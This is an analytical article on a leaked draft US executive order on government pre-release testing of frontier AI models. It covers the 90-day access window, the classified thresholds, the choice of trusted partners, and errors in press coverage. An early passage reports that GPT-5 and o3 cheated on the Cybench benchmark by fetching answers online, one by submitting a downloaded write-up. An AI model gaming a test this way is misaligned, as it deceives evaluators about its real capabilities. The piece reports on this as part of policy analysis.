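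Public tests are easy to cheat on, sometimes without anyone intending it. NIST reports that CAISI found four cases of models using answers from the internet when it ran them on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved OpenAI's o3. In one case GPT-5 downloaded someone's write-up of the task and submitted the answer. Four cases is not many, but private tests would have prevented them.

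Detailed offensive benchmarks could also give attackers a roadmap for improving their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even Hickok, a strong critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

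These are good reasons to hide the test questions but much weaker reasons to hide the threshold. The British institute publishes its difficulty levels, token limits and success rates without giving anyone an exploit. American officials could have announced that a model would be covered if it could take over a simulated company network unaided, and kept the details of the network classified. A developer who knew the threshold might train a model to fall just short of it, but unless its ability was only hidden, the model would be worse at hacking, which is not a serious problem.

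Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, he said he was concerned that the order was vague about how models would be chosen, which he thought could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was an obvious potential target because it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, the agency that would have judged its models.

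Under the draft, being labeled a covered model led only to a voluntary arrangement. Hickok compares the process unfavorably with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the criteria are public. But a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, and the draft gave the NSA no such power. Still, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini thinks a covered model would also be a strong candidate for export controls, so a company that stayed out of the program could still lose foreign sales.

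A company that disagreed with its label would have had few ways to challenge it. The draft provides no appeal, and under Section 5(c), a standard clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The company would have had to sue under some other law, and it might not have been allowed to see the test it was disputing.

Under the draft, agencies would share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is better than nothing, and including researchers is fairly generous. But the text does not explain when sharing is appropriate or whether a developer would get a full report or just a verdict, and it sets no deadline for a reply. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd took the June order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share. Hickok adds that developers' staff might not learn the results if they lack security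 clearances.

The administration has since kept more secret than the text required. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, which the White House still declined to publish. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration would not share material with everybody merely because it was unclassified. ONCD later refused to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. CAISI's public reports would have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's judgments.

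On December 6 VandeHei reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes delaying their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and likened the process to a secret regulatory regime. The article names none of these models and does not connect the decisions to the classified threshold, so it is not evidence that anyone has misused the label, though outsiders would find misuse very hard to detect.

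The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the NSA's work without publishing it. Federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation considers the added delay manageable. Someone outside the NSA could then notice a mistake, though the public still wouldn't know the threshold for coverage.

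## How would sharing a model before release have worked?

Section 3(b) of the May draft covers what a developer could do with a model that might be over the threshold. The agencies in charge of the tests had the same 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under it, a developer "would be able to" do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
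2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who would get the model early.

All of this is optional. A company could ask about its model, learn that it was covered, and go no further.

The draft gives the government no deadline to answer a company that asks about its model. A company that asked in June about a model it hoped to launch in October might still have been waiting in September, without knowing whether to plan for a government review.

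The draft also does not define "access". It could mean a login to a model running on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, which is far more dangerous to lose. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes the same criticism of the June order, which keeps this wording.

The draft would have made access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The cybersecurity and insider-risk rules would presumably have guarded against theft of the model by hackers or employees. The rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure would have kept officials from passing a company's secrets to its competitors.

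"Use" may be the most important word on the list. The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both. The rules on use could have limited officials to testing the model, or let them use it for spying and defense too. The draft leaves that choice to the agencies, including the NSA.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework officials showed companies in August limits employees' access to the models, keeps the models in high-security environments and requires detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions are sensible, but in May a developer would have had to trust the government to take them.

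### When the 90 days would have run

The 90 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. The Washington Times (2026) described the window this way the day after the canceled signing. Suppose that a developer planned to give a covered model to its trusted partners on October 1:

| Date | What could happen |
|---|---|
| July 3 | Government access begins, at the earliest |
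| July 3 to September 30 | Officials test the model, and trusted partners wait |
| October 1 | Trusted partners receive the model |
| Some later date | The developer releases the model to the public, if it chooses to |

The draft does not specify how long the partners' head start should last, but two real releases give a rough idea. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, and 12 days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, nine weeks later. With similar gaps, the public in the example would have received the model between mid-October and early December, roughly 100 to 150 days after the government could first have received it.

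The public might also never have gotten access to the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order, which uses the same wording, allows a developer and the government to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

Ninety days was a maximum, so a company could have offered a week. But the window depended on when the developer *planned* to release the model, and AI companies often change their plans. If a release planned for October 1 had slipped to November 1, officials who had started on July 3 would have had the model for 121 days. The draft does not make clear whether they would have had to give it up for a month. It is also unclear whether their access would have ended once the partners got the model.

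The 90-day window is also hard to apply to some models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April without first releasing it to partners. For a launch like that, the 90 days would presumably have counted back from the public release, though the draft does not cover this case. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date to count from. The America First Policy Institute wants to close this gap in the June order by making any system above the classified threshold subject to disclosure, whatever its stage of development.

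Another drawback of starting early is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Testers who received it on July 3 might have spent the summer testing a version that the public would never use. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the public version, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to act on the results.

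Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that 90 days is a real drawback, because a lab that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also doubt whether the government could keep up, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and shared for the full 90 days, testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time.

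The delay could also have defeated the program's purpose. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had first given the government 90 days with the model and OpenAI had declined to take part, the public would have had GPT-5.5 more than two months before Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview. Attackers would have had a powerful tool while many defenders were still waiting for theirs. A long window therefore works well only if nearly every leading developer joins. The June order's 30-day limit reduces this problem and would move the earliest start in the example to September 1.

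### What Section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

Section 3(c) is a rule about how to read Section 3. If CISA had announced that no company could release a covered model without a certificate, and had cited the order as its authority, a company challenging the requirement in court could have pointed to Section 3(c) as evidence that the president had not authorized it.

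The company would probably have won even without the clause because, as Just Security argues, the courts would quickly block a licensing system that had no statute behind it. So the clause rules out something the president had no power to do. It is still somewhat useful because it shows agency staff what the president does not want them to build.

The clause offers only narrow protection. Trump or a later president could sign another order without it, and Congress could pass a licensing law regardless of any executive order. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the June order rules out an "FDA for AI" while building what a mandatory system would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The May draft would have done the same, so if Congress had wanted licensing, the hardest technical part would already have been under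 way.

The clause also doesn't limit the government's power as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal procurement can impose the mandate that the June order disclaims. An agency could buy AI only from companies that had submitted their models for testing. A company that refused the tests could still release its model without a license, but it couldn't sell to that agency. This was a real possibility in May, since some officials had wanted such a condition, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*.

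Officials can use other laws as well. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June order with Section 3(c) intact, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. RUSI links the directive to a disagreement over a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. Access returned only after weeks of negotiation.

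Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as a stark contradiction of Section 3(c). That is fair as a description of how the administration behaved, but it reads too much into the clause, because Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes. It does not affect export-control law or stop an official from asking a company for a favor, so it was not a promise to developers that the government would leave their releases alone.

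### Dangerous findings and refusals

The day before the planned signing, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that the order would put off deciding what to do if testers found a model dangerous, and the leaked text confirms this.

Suppose that in mid-August, halfway through the window in the example, NSA testers found that the model could shut down a power company's control systems. They could have shared the finding with the developer, since Section 3(a) allows this "as appropriate". They could also have asked for stronger safeguards or a later launch, and warned power companies. But the draft does not require them to tell the developer anything, and it does not assign anyone to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the developer had gone ahead with the release on October 1, the draft would not have let officials stop it.

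Part of this gap was unavoidable, because a power to block releases would have needed a statute. But the draft could have set out a procedure without one, for example by promising developers a written report by a fixed date or naming an official to settle disputes between testers and companies. Mitchell's sources described many differences of opinion within the administration about how much protection was enough, so the drafters may have left the question open because they could not agree.

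This matters because officials who find something alarming will want to act on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that if Trump never signed the order, a White House under pressure and without an orderly process would improvise and overreach. Trump did sign it, but ten days later the administration turned to export controls.

Under the draft, companies could have refused to take part without penalty. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the June order also sets out no consequences for staying out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, from the law firm Steptoe, suggests these might be lighter scrutiny from regulators or faster government purchasing for models that officials have already examined. Such incentives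 would put companies that refused at a disadvantage, especially those that sell a lot to the government.

A company's freedom to refuse also depends on its relationship with the administration. RUSI argues that a developer has little leverage to say no if the Pentagon has just labeled it a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic.

### Could allied governments have tested the model too?

Speaking to Axios in May, a technology industry source wondered whether giving a model to the US government for up to 90 days would prevent a company from sharing it with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

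When an ally could have received a model depends on whether it counts as a "trusted partner", a term the draft doesn't define. If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as one, sending it a model is a partner release, which comes after the American window. In the example, British testers would then have started on October 1. If the institute doesn't count, nothing in the text would have stopped the developer from sending the model to both the institute and the American government on the same day in July.

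RUSI reads the June order the first way, calling the American window a "preview before the preview". The drafters may well have intended this, but the text does not describe the government's access as exclusive. The same doubt applies to the private firms that developers hire to test models before launch.

A three-month wait would have hurt Britain and other countries, including the United States. The institute ran the tests that let the public compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and it publishes its results, unlike the NSA. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that defenders around the world can benefit from access to models like Mythos. American banks and hospitals run software maintained in other countries, so they are safer when a foreign maintainer finds a flaw early. RUSI expects allies that feel shut out to work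 harder to build their own models, and other countries to rely more on open models, many of them Chinese.

Later events have not settled whether the American framework restricts testing by allies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, launched on September 1, to the British institute for testing before release, though it gave access to similar American organizations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic had not explained its decision, which may have had nothing to do with the framework. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier, so if the framework does restrict allied testing, it apparently does not do so for every model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the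 question as unresolved in October.

### Choosing the trusted partners

The case for giving trusted partners early access is that a flaw-finding model helps whoever has it first, so defenders should have it before attackers do. Anthropic was already following this principle with Mythos Preview. The draft would have given the government a formal role in choosing the partners. The aim was "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

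How much everyone else gains depends on who the partners are. If the developers of wolfSSL get the model and repair their library, every bank and hospital whose products contain the library can get the repair. If a large bank uses the model to search software that only it runs, a small bank gains nothing. Frazier and Rozenshtein's worry that firms outside the group would be less prepared for new threats applies mainly to the second case.

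This suggests giving early access first to the makers of widely shared software, and then to operators such as banks and power companies. The draft sets no such order. Even if it did, outsiders would not be entirely safe, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and a hospital that is slow to install the patch may be worse off than before.

The main objection is that officials could use the choice of partners to reward friends and punish enemies. The draft sets no criteria for choosing partners, doesn't require officials to publish the partners' names, and gives rejected organizations no appeal. Just Security reports that lawyers at A&O Shearman, who noticed the lack of criteria in the June order, advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. That is sensible advice for a client, but it is not a good sign if companies have to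 court officials to get a security tool.

The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a covered model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. That would be hard to reconcile with the draft's stated aim, though Section 5(c) would have kept the Democrats from suing to enforce the order. Commercial favoritism is probably more likely than partisan favoritism on that scale, and harder to spot. For instance, if two security firms were competing for the same hospital contracts, the one with early access would have an advantage.

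Developers could also have played favorites, since they would have helped choose the partners and some candidates would have been their customers or rivals. Under the informal arrangement for Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked the organizations, the government vetoed some of its plans to widen access, and those left out could not appeal. A formal role for the government could have improved on this, because officials know which water systems and power companies matter most to the country, but it would also have given those officials more chances to favor particular organizations.

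The draft has developers "collaborate" with the government on the selection but gives neither side an express veto, so it does not settle who decides if they disagree. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had written on May 6 that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By July the balance seemed to be moving toward the government. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need government approval. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve AI releases. But if only partners can use a model, approving the partner list is nearly the same as approving the release.

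Frazier and Rozenshtein recognize the danger of favoritism but still think the draft was worth having. Without it, they argue, the government would get access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. They are right that this is a bad approach, but the draft offers few of the stable rules they want on trusted partners. It would have moved the bargaining into an official program and left most of the terms undecided.

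Publishing the criteria and the names would have helped a good deal. There seems to be no strong security reason against it, since Anthropic named its main launch partners in April. But the administration kept them private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that in August the public and much of the industry still did not know who the trusted partners were.

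## Where do the press accounts differ from the leaked text?

Until Friday, May 22, almost everything the public knew about the order came from reporters relying on summaries or on people who had seen the draft or heard about it. Most of the reporters correctly said that the testing would be voluntary. Several got other details wrong, and some of the errors persisted after the text was public.

### How the contents came out

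On Tuesday, May 19, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on the planned order, and details reached the press the next day. According to The Information, the audience included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, along with cloud providers, chipmakers, security firms and banks.

Axios was given a readout, or summary, and a second source confirmed its contents. The other reports of Wednesday, May 20 relied on unnamed sources. Mitchell, writing in the Daily Signal, cited sources familiar with the draft. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, writing for Reuters, based their account of the order's terms on two sources, only one of whom described the 90-day window. Bloomberg's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026) drew on people familiar with the matter and Bloomberg's own earlier reporting. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give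 NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026), which credits Axios with the first report, also relied on people familiar with the plans.

Early on Thursday, May 21, Politico's reporters had five such people, according to Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Trump then called off the signing, and a second round of stories followed:

- For CNN, Gold and Holmes, in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, used several sources, one of whom described "one draft version".
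- NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* (2026) cites two people familiar with the draft.
- A Washington Post story, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026), drew on a summary of the order and two people briefed on the plans.
- CyberScoop had multiple sources, including a former federal official who had seen the latest draft.
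- Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites four people with knowledge of the matter.
- The New York Times also described the terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) relays its figures but not its sourcing.

The draft became public at 11:26 on Friday morning, when Cai (2026) posted Politico's copy in *Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Gizmodo printed the full text from its own source and said the draft had apparently leaked "far and wide".

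Two other outlets turned out to have seen documents. According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, the Washington Post had obtained an earlier draft by the time of the June signing. Nextgov/FCW cited only people as sources in its May stories, but its June story, which Washington Technology ran as *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), refers to "an earlier outline" that its reporters had viewed.

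Some secondary accounts have the dates wrong. PPC Land (2026) says the draft was shared on "Tuesday, May 20" and the signing was planned for "Thursday, May 22", but those dates were a Wednesday and a Friday. The timestamp on Bloomberg's story can also mislead, because it reads May 21 in universal time, when it was still the evening of May 20 in Washington.

### Claims compared with the text

Eight more press accounts belong in the comparison. Three appeared around the planned signing: a Reuters brief by Srivastava that condensed The Information's story; ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, which drew on other outlets' reports; and a Quartz story on the postponement (2026). The other five came out after Trump signed the June order on June 2 and look back at the May draft: Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), The Next Web's *Trump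 quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, and a June 2 Washington Times story (2026).

| Claim | Who reported it | What is in the May draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would share models "at least 90 days" ahead | Axios, May 20 | "Up to 90 days", which is a maximum |
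| They would share models 14 to 90 days ahead | The New York Times, as relayed by Broadband Breakfast | Up to 90 days, with no minimum |
| The days count back from public release | Axios, Freifeld and colleagues, The Information, Wendler and colleagues, The Philadelphia Inquirer, CyberScoop | They count back from planned release to "other trusted partners" |
| ONCD would write the framework | Mitchell | Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the job; ONCD has a consulting role |
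| CISA, ONCD and the White House science office would be among those working out which models to cover | NBC News | CISA shares the job with Treasury and the NSA; the other two only consult |
| The clearinghouse would fix flaws in unreleased AI models | Gold and Holmes; similarly Axios, May 21 | It would deal with flaws in software generally |
| The Pentagon would set up the clearinghouse | ITPro | The Treasury would |
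| The order would revamp existing information-sharing programs | Bloomberg | It would create a new clearinghouse |
| Developers would have to share models or give notice of them | Quartz, Srivastava; ITPro ("could be forced") | Sharing is voluntary, and no clause requires notice |
| The May draft made the 90-day review compulsory | The Next Web, WIRED, both in June | Same as above |
| The ban on licensing was new in June (implied) | Defense One, The Washington Times | Section 3(c) already contained it |
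| The US Tech Force clause was new in June | The Washington Times | It is clause 2(f) |

These differences may have arisen because reporters heard about different versions of the order, or because they or their sources left something out when summarizing it.

### Did reporters see different versions?

There was certainly more than one version of the draft. CNN's sources described "one version" with a window of up to 90 days, and the Washington Post reported that some details were still under discussion on Wednesday. This may explain some of the errors in the press accounts, but perhaps not all of them.

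Bloomberg's account probably differs from the leaked text because its May 20 story explicitly repeated a description from earlier in the month that may have been out of date by then.

An earlier draft could also explain why Mitchell's story put ONCD in charge of the framework. A source told Reuters that the order was the work of four White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but the source did not mention the Treasury. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed over who was responsible for what, so an earlier draft might well have given ONCD the lead. A simpler possibility is that ONCD hosted Tuesday's briefing, and people who attended may have assumed it would also run the plan. The 60-day deadline in Mitchell's story matches the leaked text, which is consistent with either explanation.

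The published accounts don't establish where the 14-day figure in the Times' range of 14 to 90 days came from. CNN reported that some companies preferred a window of about that length, and one of the Post's sources expected companies to commit to a "roughly two-week advance look". The Times may therefore have combined the companies' figure with the government's maximum, or both numbers may have come from a single draft.

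Axios's "at least 90 days" looks more like a slip. The Information's sources said "up to 90 days" the same day, and Axios also said "up to 90 days" on May 21. A 90-day minimum would also have been an odd request in a voluntary program when companies were insisting on two weeks. Still, the difference mattered to developers, who could offer far less than 90 days under the leaked text.

Several reporters may also have relied on the same summary. Axios and CNN both described a section called "covered frontier models", and NBC also reported two main sections. The leaked draft has five sections, none with that name; the one on AI models is headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". None of the three outlets mentioned Section 4, on prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Perhaps the drafters added that section late. But Axios had a readout, the Post had a summary and Nextgov/FCW had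 an outline, and these may have been the same document or closely related ones. If so, some of the draft's details were lost before any reporter got involved.

### What shortening can explain

The most common discrepancy concerns public release, and it can be explained without assuming a second version of the draft. Gizmodo's introduction describes access "up to 90 days before their wider release", but the full text directly below it counts the days back from release to "other trusted partners". Cai, who also had the document, wrote only that developers could submit models as much as 90 days "before releasing them". Both phrases are natural shorthand, and most of the earlier ones presumably were too. The Washington Times was more careful on May 22, writing that the government's preview would come "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public".

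Freifeld and colleagues reported that developers would give the government their models 90 days before public release and "also give pre-public access" to infrastructure providers such as banks. A bank reading this could reasonably have expected to receive a model at about the same time as the NSA. This wording obscured a drawback of the leaked text, under which the bank would have received the model later than the NSA, and only if it became a partner.

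The Information described a voluntary framework for developers "to inform the government about planned new AI releases". Srivastava's summary of that report for Reuters said that under the voluntary framework developers "would be required to notify" the government. The summary added the requirement, which nearly contradicts the word "voluntary". ITPro wrote that developers "could be forced" to hand over models, but it cited Axios, which had reported a "voluntary framework". Quartz left out the word "voluntary".

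The mistake about the clearinghouse probably has a similar cause. The draft calls it an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and someone who knew only that name could easily think it was meant to repair AI models. Nothing suggests that any draft limited it to unreleased models. ITPro may have assigned it to the Pentagon because the Pentagon and the Treasury had separate tasks with the same 30-day deadline.

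NBC's list of agencies could also reflect which ones it chose to name. In June, when the signed order was public, Washington Technology reported that the White House science office, NIST, CISA "and others" had 60 days to build the classified tests. Both the draft and the signed order give the science office and NIST only a consulting role, so a reporter could produce a list like NBC's even from the final text.

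### Why the errors continued in June

By June 2, when some of the largest errors appeared, the May draft had been public for 11 days, so differences between versions are a much weaker excuse. The Next Web wrote that the draft had proposed a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period" and given the government "formal evaluation authority". It also reported that the administration had softened reporting requirements for developers, but the May draft contained no such requirements. *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*, which the same outlet published before the planned signing, had correctly described the framework as voluntary. WIRED wrote that the earlier proposal "would have required" access 90 days in advance, although it also reported that officials had made few substantive changes beyond shortening the window.

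The draft Trump declined to sign was not compulsory. These writers may have confused it with proposals from earlier in the spring, some of which were.

Most reports on licensing wrongly imply, without stating it, that the draft did not ban licensing. Defense One wrote that "the new version of the order also forbids" licensing, just after describing the older outline. The outline may have left out the ban, but the same story also compares the signed order with Politico's copy of the draft, which contains the ban in full.

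The May draft already named NIST's director, and the signed June order added the commerce secretary. Defense One and Washington Technology also misreported this change. Both said the June order has the commerce secretary work "through the Director of" NIST, a caveat they said was missing from the draft.

Axios called the May version one with "stricter requirements". The 90-day window was stricter in that it was longer, but it was optional. Axios's source credited David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, with securing the 30-day window, a voluntary framework, and agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the ban on licensing. All of this may be true, since the source gave no dates. But the leaked draft already contained every point except the 30-day window, so Sacks could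 not have won the others between May 21 and June 2.

Some outlets reported the change accurately. The Washington Post, as GigaLaw summarizes it, found the signed order "largely the same" as the draft it had obtained, apart from the shorter review period. Cybersecurity Dive called the review period the only part that differed significantly. The administration had moved from a compulsory scheme to a voluntary one before the draft leaked, but readers of the other accounts could easily have concluded that the last-minute objections caused that change.

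## How did compulsory review become voluntary?

Review was voluntary in the draft that leaked in May, but not in some of the plans reporters had described earlier that month. On May 4 the press began to report that the White House might review AI models before release. On May 6 a senior official compared the plan to drug approval, and on May 8 Bloomberg described a draft order with no mandatory tests. There is good evidence that officials considered making review compulsory, but much less that they wrote this into the order. Later accounts often say that the order first compelled companies and that officials then weakened it.

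### Four kinds of review

Words like "vetting" and "review" can describe arrangements that ask very different things of a developer.

| Kind of review | What a developer must do | Can officials block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Submit the model and wait for approval | Yes |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Submit the model for testing | No |
| Compulsory notice | Tell the government about the model or hand over its own test results | No |
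| Voluntary access | Nothing | No |

Biden's 2023 order imposed a form of compulsory notice by requiring developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Axios corrected its article *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* to explain that Biden's order did not have the government run independent tests.

Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. This would have made it nearly compulsory for companies with large federal contracts, but a company without any could easily have ignored it.

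### The first reports

On May 4, The New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and government officials. The group would have examined ways to oversee new models, possibly including a formal government review. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which summarizes the story, some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release. White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans the week before.

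The first order that the press described would have created a committee that could have recommended any of the four kinds of review. Even "first access" could have meant compulsory testing or voluntary access, depending on whether a developer could refuse.

The Reuters summary in Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026) describes the review as "formal" but does not call it mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* went further by putting "mandatory" in the headline.

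Axios reported the same day that ONCD was discussing a separate framework, which would require the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Two sources called it fairly far along, and one of them said work on it began before the release of Mythos. The requirement fell on the Pentagon, so a developer could still have released a model to the public without any test.

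On May 5 Politico reported that the White House was considering a vetting system under which the leading AI companies might have to take each new model to the government before launch. Of the proposals reported in those two days, this was the closest to licensing. Politico had seven anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s Potential New AI Executive Order May Take a Swipe at Anthropic*. Four of them said the order might also prohibit companies from "interfering" with the government's use of AI, apparently a reference to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

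Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors' control over how agencies use AI* (2026) reports that agencies were circulating draft language that asserted the government's right to decide how it uses the technology it buys. The documents also addressed cyber threats from models like Mythos Preview. It was unclear whether the contracting language belonged to the planned order, and the leaked May draft has no such provision. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, reported on May 7 that the White House had worked on several draft orders and that officials were still arguing over which would reach the president. Reporters who wrote about "the order" that week may have been hearing about more than one.

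### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made the strongest public statement. He told Fox Business on May 6 that officials were "studying, possibly" an executive order on future models that might create vulnerabilities. Those models would go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

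A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so taken literally, this was a licensing proposal. But Hassett did not say who would judge the models or whether a company could refuse. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said it was unclear whether testing would be mandatory.

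The remark alarmed the industry. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, told Politico that approval would be "a huge issue for any company" if officials could withhold it. A firm whose rival got approval first might lose weeks or months of sales. This is a serious objection to licensing, but a much weaker one to a system in which officials test a model and cannot stop its release.

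The White House began to back away the same night. Chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration would empower "America’s great innovators, not bureaucracy", without mentioning testing or approval. On Thursday a senior official was more direct, saying that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, not regulation, Politico reported in *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

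The rest of the interview does little to soften Hassett's remark. He said officials were making sure Mythos had been "tested left and right" before its release, that any testing would quite likely extend to all AI companies, and that "it's incumbent on us to build a system". His only real hedge was the word "possibly". He had probably presented one option as if it were the plan.

Hassett may also not have been close to the drafting. On May 11, he indicated that Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles were coordinating the work. The Washington Post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*, reported that the drafters included Cairncross, science adviser Michael Kratsios and White House staff secretary Will Scharf. Hassett is on neither list, though the Post's was not complete.

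On May 8, two days after Hassett's interview, Bloomberg Government reported that the planned order would not require companies to let the government test their models. Its sources said that "earlier thinking" about mandatory approval was falling out of favor and that the order now emphasized voluntary participation. A voluntary version probably already existed when Hassett spoke, though officials could have rewritten the order in those two days.

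Hassett himself retreated on Monday, May 11, telling CNBC that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). This did not rule out having an existing agency approve models. He added that Trump might decide the current system was "working well enough" and issue no order.

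Here is how the main reports and statements compare:

| Date | Source | Plan described | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4 | The New York Times | Working group to study oversight, with formal review as an option | Undecided |
| May 4 | Axios | Pentagon-led tests of models that governments use | A condition of government use |
| May 5 | Politico | Developers might have to go through the government before release | Licensing, or possibly compulsory testing |
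| May 6 | Hassett on Fox Business | Release after a model is "proven safe" | Licensing, if taken literally |
| May 7 | Mitchell | Some officials want review as a condition of government contracts | A condition of sale to the government |
| May 8 | Bloomberg Government | Cooperation with companies, with no mandatory tests | Voluntary access |
| May 20 | Axios | Early sharing of models under a "voluntary framework" | Voluntary access |

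None of these describes compulsory notice. That idea comes from the mistaken Reuters brief of May 20.

### Who wanted what

The plan then stalled, a delay that Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) attributed to disagreement among officials and Trump's trip to China that week. Officials disagreed about how strict the testing should be and who should do it. Some wanted the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, to do the testing, and others wanted the national security agencies to do it.

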